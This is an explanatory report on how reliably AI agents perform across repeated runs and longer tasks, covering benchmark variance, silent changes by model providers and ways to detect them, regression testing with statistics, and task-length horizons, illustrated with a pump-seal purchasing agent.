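Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with automated tests that check whether the agent fixed them. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran every task ten times with each combination. The success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten rounds, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation, and increased it for some combinations. Someone who tried two versions of an agent once each could easily mistake a difference of this size for an improvement.

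The overall success rate also hides changes on individual tasks, since a new failure on one task cancels a new success on another. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports two runs of a baseline agent on the same 100 tasks at temperature 0. The agent succeeded on 88 tasks in the first run and 91 in the second. Six successes became failures and nine failures became successes, so 15 outcomes changed even though the total rose by only three. A manager who cares about one particular order needs to compare the runs task by task.

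Running an agent several times on each task shows how much of its success is dependable. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models in the Bjarnason study, succeeded on 34.4% of runs with one harness. If that rate had applied equally to every task, it would have solved only about 0.5% of tasks in all five runs. It actually solved 15.5%, so it was dependable on some bugs and erratic on others. Devstral-2, a stronger model, averaged 63.5% with the other harness and solved 49.1% of tasks in all five runs.

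Li and colleagues tested 18 newer models 20 times on each of their business tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate:

| Model | Average success | Succeeded on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3's average success rate is only 9 points below Opus 5's, but about 69% of its successes came on tasks it also failed at least once, compared with about 29% for Opus 5. A buyer who saw only the averages would badly underestimate this difference. Even a task that Opus 5 completed in all 20 runs could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, judging by those runs alone.

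*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. It gave agents 33 tasks involving items such as temporary download links and access tokens, which they had to copy exactly and use before they expired. The agents attempted each task three times at temperature 0 with a simulated clock. All the runs had the same result in 86.6% of 733 combinations of model and task.

That figure includes many tasks that a model failed every time. The best model succeeded on 77.8% of runs, Llama 3.3 70B on 7.1%, and some small models on none. Three runs are also too few to detect moderate unreliability. An agent that succeeded 95% of the time on every task would get three matching results on about 86% of tasks, but would succeed in all 20 runs on only 36%. So the figure from Wang and colleagues is less reassuring than it looks, and it doesn't conflict with the results over 20 runs.

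More usefully, Wang and colleagues found that eight of the 33 tasks produced most of the variation, while results on the other 25 hardly varied. They call the eight timing-sensitive, although two seem to depend more on handling long strings of characters. Typical cases involved a link that was about to expire or a service that rejected requests that came too fast, so a small delay could decide whether the run succeeded. The pump-seal order has similar time limits, such as a quote that is valid for 15 minutes or a supplier that stops taking orders at noon on Friday. The company should include these in its tests, because an agent tested only on quotes that never expire will look more consistent than it is.

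### Where runs start to differ

Runs of the same agent usually diverge early. In the runs Bjarnason and colleagues examined, the first different token came within the first 1% of the text. With DeepSWE-preview and one harness, the median position of that token was fifth at temperature 1 and 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens before one run continued with "search" and the other with "check". The first run then searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

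Most pairs of runs end alike despite such early differences, so a difference in tool calls is a better warning sign. In Yagubyan's 1,140 runs, all at temperature 1, 90.2% were correct where the order of tools was most stable (a similarity of at least 0.90), compared with 61.2% where it was less stable. The arguments passed to the tools varied more, but their variation had no such link to success. Yagubyan suggests using the stability of tool order as a measure of reliability, since no one has to grade the results. In the seals example, this would catch a run that skipped the stock check, but not one that ordered the wrong quantity. The correlation between tool order and success was also modest, at 0.32, and the six models tested are now old.

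When runs differed in their tool use, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time, so Yagubyan proposes comparing just those steps with a reference run. That would miss the run that applies the $5,000 limit only to the seals, because it searches the catalogue and checks the stock like any other run and differs only when it places the order.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose the same types of action from run to run but carry them out in a different order. An agent can check the stock before or after asking for quotes without consequence, but it matters a great deal whether it checks before or after buying.

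### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 26 customer-service tasks and 165 research tasks that required web browsing and other tools. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while the study's overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on the open-ended research tasks. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that higher accuracy ensures consistency only when accuracy is near perfect, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models get better.

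That overall score combines consistency with resistance to disturbances and how well the agent judges its own chances of success, so it doesn't directly measure variation between runs. But Rabanser and colleagues also report that consistency itself improved little. Sensitivity to paraphrase fell modestly in the newest models. Most of the leading models handled reworded customer-service requests well, but several did clearly worse on reworded research tasks, because a slightly different reading could lead to a completely different search. Ordering a listed part from an approved supplier is more like a customer-service request, so rewording should affect the manager's agent less.

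The same study found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more. Another likely reason is that the measure gives a perfect score to a model that fails a task every time, so a weak model will look very consistent on tasks it can't do.

Results on other recent models give the optimists more support. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents decide, three times each, whether samples of financial data showed that returns were predictable. Three newer models reached the same conclusion all three times on 70 to 85% of samples, while the older Qwen3-32B did so on 45% of one set and 15% of another. Each set had only 20 samples, but the gap is large. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3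 equalled its pass@3 on one group of tasks, so no task in that group had mixed results. On another group, 11 of 13 agents got no task right all three times. The repeated attempts indicate that this was due to persistent weakness rather than bad luck.

Capability seems to help, especially on tasks well within a model's reach, and models released since these tests may do better still, but measurement is still necessary. With a 99% success rate, the chance of completing 100 orders without a failure is 37%. A rate of 99.9% raises that to 90%, but a company would need 2,995 clean runs to confirm that rate. As failures get rarer, testing finds fewer of them, and the company depends more on checks that catch a bad order before it goes out. People will probably also give better agents larger tasks, which have more steps at which runs can diverge.

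### When another attempt helps

Variation is sometimes an advantage. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. In coding, a second attempt may find a fix that the first one missed. DeepSWE-preview's success rate rose from 34.4% with one attempt to 52.9% with five. With the other harness, it solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, so lowering the temperature to make it more consistent would have lost about a third of its successes. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the business tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% in all 20.

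A high pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. Software fixes meet both conditions because automated tests identify the working fix and the company deletes the rest. The business tasks meet them only inside the test environment, where Li and colleagues could inspect the final records and restore the original state after each attempt. A live ordering system has no such reset, so if the agent needs three attempts to buy the seals correctly, the company may own 120 seals, 80 of them wrong.

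Retries also do little about a persistent weakness. The patchy agent from the earlier comparison fails its tenth kind of order no matter how often it tries. When Wang and colleagues reran 42 failed runs by GPT-5.1 without a hint, six succeeded. When they told the agent what type of error it had made, eight succeeded, a difference too small to establish that the hint helped. In one case, the agent failed again after being told it had been sending requests too fast, and Wang and colleagues think such hints encourage even more requests.

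For the pump seals, a retry is safe as long as the agent has only read information, asked for quotes or prepared a draft. The company can therefore disconnect the order tool while the agent prepares several drafts. Ordinary software then checks the part number, quantity, supplier and total price, and submits one draft that passes. If each draft has a 90% chance of being right, the drafts are independent and the checks are accurate, three drafts will include a good one 99.9% of the time. But if the agent has misunderstood the task, all three may be wrong in the same way.

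After the agent has submitted an order, running the task again makes a second real purchase unless the supplier's system detects the duplicate request. This can happen even if the first run ended with an error, because the error may have come after the supplier accepted the order. Once the order tool has been called, the harness should therefore never restart the whole run automatically. It should first check whether the supplier has the order, and let the agent try again only if it doesn't.

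## Checking whether an agent has changed since it was tested

Suppose the pump-seal agent got 19 of 20 test orders right in September. By December, the provider may have changed the agent without changing its name, so the September result may no longer describe the agent the company is using. The company can prevent some of these changes by requesting a fixed version of the model, but it can discover the others only by checking the agent again.

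### What a pinned version fixes

A company pins a model version by requesting it by its exact identifier, so that the provider does not substitute a newer one. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and the configuration unchanged for as long as an identifier exists. The commitment does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the token-sampling software, and an update to any of these can slightly change how the model behaves. It also does not cover the harness or the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the harness sends.

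| What can change | Does pinning the model protect against it? | What else the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, until the provider retires the version | Run an open-weight model itself |
| Numerical precision | Partly: it should stop the provider from storing the weights in fewer bits, but the server's arithmetic can still change | Test regularly |
| Serving software | No | Test regularly |
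| Default reasoning effort | No, if the agent product chooses the effort | Set the effort explicitly |
| System prompt | No | Write its own, or fix the version of the harness |
| Context handling | No | Fix the version of the harness |
| Tools | No | Keep old versions of its own tools, and test those it doesn't control |

An alias, a name that the provider can point at a newer model, is easy to mistake for a pinned version. Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the latest dated version of that model, while the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is fixed. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI moved its "chat-latest" alias to a new model on November 24, 2026, and it recommends other models for production use. OpenAI also counts changes in how a model responds to the same prompt as "backwards-compatible", and advises customers to pin versions and test their own applications.

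A company that runs its own harness can hold the prompt, the tools and the effort setting constant as well, but one that buys a finished agent usually has less control. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third. Staying on one version of a harness has a drawback too, because the company keeps any bug in that version after everyone else has received the repair.

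### Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, which other companies use to build agents. The models' weights stayed the same, and developers who called the models directly through the API saw no change.

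| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| New instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had been much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program, but users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium, and after more complaints it reversed the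 change.

The second change was meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn. The model kept working, but it gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Users saw an agent that forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool calls.

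A purchasing agent built on the same kit could easily have run into this bug. Suppose it asks two suppliers for quotes in the afternoon and the replies arrive the next morning. It rejects the first supplier because freight brings the order to $5,030, and a few turns later it no longer has the reasoning behind that decision. A test in which simulated suppliers answer at once would never trigger the bug, so the company's tests should include a pause of more than an hour.

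The third change was an instruction in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final message. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, it ran a wider set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. Ordinary variation between runs can easily hide drops of this size.

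Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. The first complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones, and neither staff use nor Anthropic's tests reproduced the problem. The idle-session bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from the investigators, who took more than a week to confirm the cause.

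Anthropic said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public, and that it would test every change to the system prompt on each model separately. Changes that might make the agent less capable now get a trial period, a wider set of tests and a gradual release. Anthropic also improved its automated code reviewer. When it reviewed the faulty change again with all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. These measures should help, but customers can't check how well Anthropic applies them.

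The customer can, however, check the requests. All three changes altered what the harness sent to the model: one lowered the effort value, one added a command to discard old reasoning, and one added a line to the system prompt. A company that saves every request in full, as it needs to do anyway to explain differences between runs, could have found all three without running any test orders, by comparing March's requests with February's and late April's with early April's.

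### When the fault is in the service

Comparing requests does not help if the provider's servers are at fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults from August and September 2025. The first began on August 5, when the service initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A user's later requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had bad results repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

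Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Anthropic exposed it while trying to correct a mismatch in numerical precision between parts of the calculation. The bug could remove the most probable token from consideration, but only for certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Pinning the model would not have prevented any of these faults.

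Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. A customer's own tests could easily have missed the first fault. If 0.8% of runs go to a faulty server and each run stays on one server, there is only a 38% chance that any of 60 test runs will reach a faulty server.

Some complaints are never traced to a clear cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints and found no single large fault. The team believed that several shifts in behavior had combined with smaller bugs. Some of the shifts came from new features such as compaction, which shortens a long history.

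### Monitoring a hosted model from outside

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a cheap test for changes in the model or its servers. It uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, which some services return on request. The test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. Even if nothing has changed, the values fluctuate a little because of the rounding effects that other users' requests cause. The test therefore collects many readings from an earlier and a later period, averages them for each token, and calculates

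$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods and $n$ is the number of tokens. To find out whether $S$ is unusually large, the test shuffles the readings between the periods many times and recalculates it. If hardly any shuffle gives so large a value, something has probably changed.

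In trials on small open-weight models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training). Hourly monitoring of one model would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each endpoint is one provider's service for one model. They had no confirmed changes to check against, so they used a strict rule and reported a change only if $S$ was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which many competing companies host. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. An open-weight model is certain to be the more stable choice only if the buyer also runs the server.

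The test cannot distinguish new weights from a new chip or a software update. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The test also bypasses the harness, so it would have missed all three changes described in Anthropic's April postmortem. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities.

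*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for log probabilities. Its method looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At temperature 0, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so only one of the tokens appears. To find these prompts, the method sends random short inputs three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. It then resends five of them regularly and compares the answers with the originals.

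At GPT-4.1 prices, this costs about $2.20 a year, which is more than the log-probability test but far less than other methods that use only the output. The best of those costs $67 a year and is slightly less accurate. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method found lasting changes on eight. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests that named Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters.

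The method works best at temperature 0, which several leading services no longer accept. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because it requires access to the first word the model generates. So for many of the newest closed models, a company will have to rely on testing the agent on its own tasks. It needs these tests anyway, because a tiny shift in the response to "x" does not show whether the agent still buys the right seals.

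### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known claim that a hosted model had got worse shows how such tests can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in the March 2023 version to 10% in the June version. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model less capable.

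The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. The test tried to run the whole reply and counted it as a failure, whether or not the code inside was correct. They found a similar flaw in a test in which GPT-4 had to say whether numbers were prime. All the numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that nearly always answered "prime" scored far higher than one that nearly always answered "not prime". Neither result showed that the model had lost an ability.

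The study is also weak evidence of silent changes because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, it explicitly compared two different versions. It shows what can happen when a customer moves from one version to the next. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) mistakenly describe the study's drop from 52% to 10% as happening "without any version change".

The change in format could still stop orders from going out. If the pump-seal harness accepts only a bare order form, it won't be able to read one that the new model has wrapped in formatting marks, even if the model has chosen the right seal at the right price. The company should therefore record separately whether the harness could read the agent's output and whether the order was right, because a formatting problem may take an hour to fix, whereas a model that misreads the price cap may be unusable.

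### Keeping a regression set

A regression set is a fixed collection of test tasks that the company reruns to check whether anything has got worse. The purchasing set should contain real past orders, each with a definition of success that the company wrote in advance. It should also include orders the agent should refuse, such as one where every approved supplier is too expensive. Otherwise an agent that always buys would get a perfect score, just as the model that always answered "prime" did.

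Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping the tests by the kind of damage a failure would do and setting a threshold for each group. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, but it must produce valid formatting every time and never break a security rule. The purchasing agent might have to choose the right part in 95% of tests, while a single order above $5,000 or from an unapproved supplier would fail it. With one overall score, an improvement in choosing parts could hide a new tendency to overspend.

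They tried the approach on 25 programming prompts, with three to five runs each and mostly manual checks. In one case, Sonnet 4's code for a database passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suggest that the provider had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. That is possible, but a model that samples its output can easily pass once and fail once without any change, so the company has to compare success rates over many runs.

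The tests should use the same account, harness version and settings as real orders, except that the order tool should point to a test copy of the supplier's system. Anthropic's staff missed problems partly because not all of them were using the public version. The company should rerun the set on a schedule, such as weekly, and before each of its own changes, including a new prompt or tool. It should save the harness version with each result, along with the prompts and settings it already records.

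If the agent fails, it should lose the ability to place orders on its own. It can still prepare drafts for the manager to approve, so purchasing doesn't have to stop. If the company caused the failure by changing a prompt or moving to a new model, it can go back to the previous setup, provided it kept a working copy and the provider still offers the old model. If the fault is in the provider's servers, going back doesn't help, and the company needs a second provider that has passed the same tests or an employee who can order seals by hand.

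### How large a drop counts as a change

In September the agent got 19 of 20 orders right. Suppose that in December it gets 16 of 20. This drop from 95% to 80% does not establish that the agent has changed. If it hasn't, chance determined how the five failures were split between the two tests. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives a 34% probability that chance would split them at least as unevenly as one and four.

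The same percentages are much stronger evidence with three times as many runs. If the agent got 57 of 60 orders right in September and 48 of 60 in December, it failed three times in the first month and twelve in the second. An unchanged agent would split those 15 failures at least that unevenly only 2.5% of the time, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

| September | December | Probability of so uneven a split without a change |
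|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 34% |
| 57 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 2.5% |

A result like the first one doesn't show that the agent is unchanged either. If its true success rate had fallen from 95% to 80%, a comparison with 20 runs on each side would find a statistically significant difference at the 5% level only about one time in six. With 60 runs on each side, it would do so about 60% of the time. After 16 successes in 20 runs, the company should have the manager approve orders while it runs the larger comparison. It should count only the new runs, because it decided to continue testing when the first 20 looked bad, so including them would bias the result.

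The 5% level also produces false alarms. If the company makes this comparison every week, an agent that never changes will fail it up to two or three times a year. The company should therefore repeat the test before it spends days looking for a cause. But it should not wait for statistical significance if the agent breaks an absolute rule. One order from an unapproved supplier is enough reason to take away the agent's access to the order tool, whether or not the agent did the same thing in September.

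### When the provider retires the version

Providers eventually retire pinned versions. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on November 30, about 14 months after the date in the model's identifier. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialised ones, but sometimes only two weeks for previews, and it can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons.

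After Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so an agent that uses it stops working until someone chooses a replacement. This can delay a company's orders, but the company notices. Some services instead switch customers to a newer model. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of some GPT-4o installations from March 9, 2026, about three weeks before that model's retirement. A company that missed the announcement might not have known that a different model was placing its orders.

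A migration can also force changes to the harness. Anthropic removed the temperature setting for every model in the API version dated October 21, 2026, and a request that includes it now returns an error. Vendors can withdraw testing tools too. OpenAI is withdrawing its testing service, Evals, and directing customers to another product, so a company that tests an agent should keep its regression set in its own files.

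The notice period is the only time when the company can run the old and new models side by side. OpenAI advises customers to compare them on representative requests before they switch. For the pump seals, the company could run the same 60 orders through both models in the same week, so that differences in the harness or the test catalogue don't affect the comparison. If the new model does worse, the company still has some weeks to rewrite the prompt, try another model or arrange for a person to approve orders. It should also save the old model's complete trajectories, since it can't produce any more after the retirement date.

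## Estimating how reliability falls as a task gets longer

An agent may need 20 steps to order the pump seals, counting each tool call as one step. If it does well, the manager may ask it to restock every spare part for the yearly shutdown, which could take several hundred steps. The company has to predict how the agent will do on the long task from how it did on the short one. The simplest method is to assume that every step has the same chance of failing.

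### If every step carries the same risk

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability $p$, that no step affects another, and that a single error spoils the run. Two steps then both succeed with probability $p \times p$, and $N$ steps all succeed with probability

$$P = p^N$$

At 99% per step, the agent completes the 20-step order 82% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To find the length at which the success rate drops to some level $s$, set $p^N = s$ and take logarithms:

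$$N = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of one half, this gives a task length of 69 steps when each step succeeds 99% of the time, and 693 steps at 99.9%. When errors are rare, $N$ is close to $0.69/(1-p)$, so the length is inversely proportional to the error rate. Raising per-step reliability by 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, removes nine out of ten errors, so the agent can take on tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate.

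Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks hide progress. When a model's accuracy per step improves from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the gains seem to be shrinking, yet the length of task it can complete half the time doubles with each improvement.

Tasks must be much shorter for an agent to complete them with high reliability. An agent that succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time can complete a 693-step task about half the time, but it can reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 10 steps or fewer.

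### Whether later steps are as safe as earlier ones

To test whether the risk stays constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that required no planning. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

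Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total, so one mistake did not make later turns count as wrong. The decline might have come from the longer prompt or from the model's earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

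With an error-free history, the small models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone can reduce accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But as the number of errors in the history increased, even the largest models became less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text will tend to follow a series of mistakes with another one.

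Models that reason before they answer avoided this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones, and they did not refer to the earlier answers in their reasoning. This is encouraging because the leading models of 2026 also reason before they act. But a purchasing agent has to use its earlier results, such as a part number it found ten steps ago, even if they are wrong.

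A step can also get harder because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The model got the same 24 opening steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. On gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps, the drop was 31.5 percentage points. In a follow-up experiment on Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens.

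Both models are small and the task is artificial, so the drop would probably be a different size for a leading model that orders parts. Still, a success rate that a company measures on single orders may not hold when the same order is the first of thirty in one prompt.

### Whether errors are independent

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for dependence between steps in about 7,000 runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 practical tasks three times each. Lee counted a tool call as off the path if half or fewer of the successful runs at that task had used the tool. Lee analyzed cases in which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task. In these cases, the baseline rate of off-path calls was 18.1%, and one off-path call raised the chance that the next would also be off the path by 22.7 percentage points.

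Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift. Some of the effect may be harmless, because an agent that opens an unusual tool often needs several calls to use it. The effect was nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points). The result is good evidence that unusual calls come in groups, but weaker evidence that one causes the next or that they make the run fail.

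If errors come in groups as well, the simple formula can be too pessimistic. Suppose the agent makes errors on 1% of steps on average, but each error raises the chance of another at the next step to 30%. Then 49% of 100-step runs contain no errors, compared with 37% if errors are independent, because the same number of errors falls on fewer runs. The runs that do go wrong contain about two errors each instead of 1.6, so they are harder to repair.

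### Counting the errors that get repaired

The simple formula also assumes that nobody ever corrects a mistake. If the agent makes an error on a fraction $e$ of steps, and it or the harness repairs a fraction $r$ of those errors in time, the success rate becomes

$$P = \bigl(1-e(1-r)\bigr)^N$$

If 1% of steps contain an error and 80% of those errors are repaired, only one step in 500 leaves a lasting error. A 100-step task then succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 37% without repair, and the task length at which the success rate falls to one half rises from 69 steps to 346. Raising the repair rate from 80% to 90% would double that length, and so would halving the number of errors. A company that cannot change the model will usually find it more practical to improve repair.

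A repair is in time only if it comes before the error has consequences. If the agent notices a wrong part number while it is comparing quotes, it can look up the right one. If it notices only after the supplier has shipped the seals, it has to return them and perhaps pay a fee. The repair rate also depends on how visible the error is. An agent will usually correct a search that returns nothing, but it may never question a tool that returns a wrong but plausible price, so a repair rate measured on obvious mistakes will be too high for mistakes that are harder to notice. Sinha and colleagues found that telling the model to check its own answers did not fully stop earlier mistakes from causing new ones.

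### Do agents have a half-life?

Steps are hard to compare between tasks, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs an agent on many tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%. It indicates how demanding a task is rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

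Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute of human work in the task. The success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon $h$ as its half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is the $p^N$ formula with minutes in place of steps. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord showed that this curve fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

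The idea also predicts that the 80% horizon will be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5 fits less well. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, whereas a constant risk would give 44 minutes at 80%.

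The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily for longer tasks. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

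In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $k$ determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant when $k=1$ and falls when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ clustered around 0.6 for agents and were significantly below 1 for every model. For humans, $k$ was about 0.37.

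The data do not establish Ord's conclusion that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds, because the same curve appears if every task has a constant failure rate and some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose that for half of all tasks the success rate halves with each hour of length, and for the other half it drops by 5% with each hour. At a length of one hour, 27.5% of attempts fail. Going from four hours to five removes only 8% of the remaining successes, because agents have already failed at most of the risky tasks by then. The overall failure rate falls even though the rate for each task is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves the stronger result that a curve of this kind could look exactly the same even if the failure rate were rising within every task.

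Repeated runs help test whether the risk of failure stays constant as an agent works. If it did, four runs of one task would be as risky as one run of a task four times as long. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time would then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, the length at which one run succeeds half the time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the four-run length was shorter by a factor of only 2.3, so making a task four times as long lowers the chance of success more than running it four times. Either agents fail at a rising rate as they work, or some steps become harder when they belong to a longer task, as in Zhao's arithmetic experiment. METR's data cannot separate these explanations because they record only whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong.

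*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, still lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on them. But both of Zhao's explanations give a company reason to prefer several short runs to one long one.

### The newest measured task lengths

METR published its latest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In March 2025, the best model could finish tasks that take a person about an hour.

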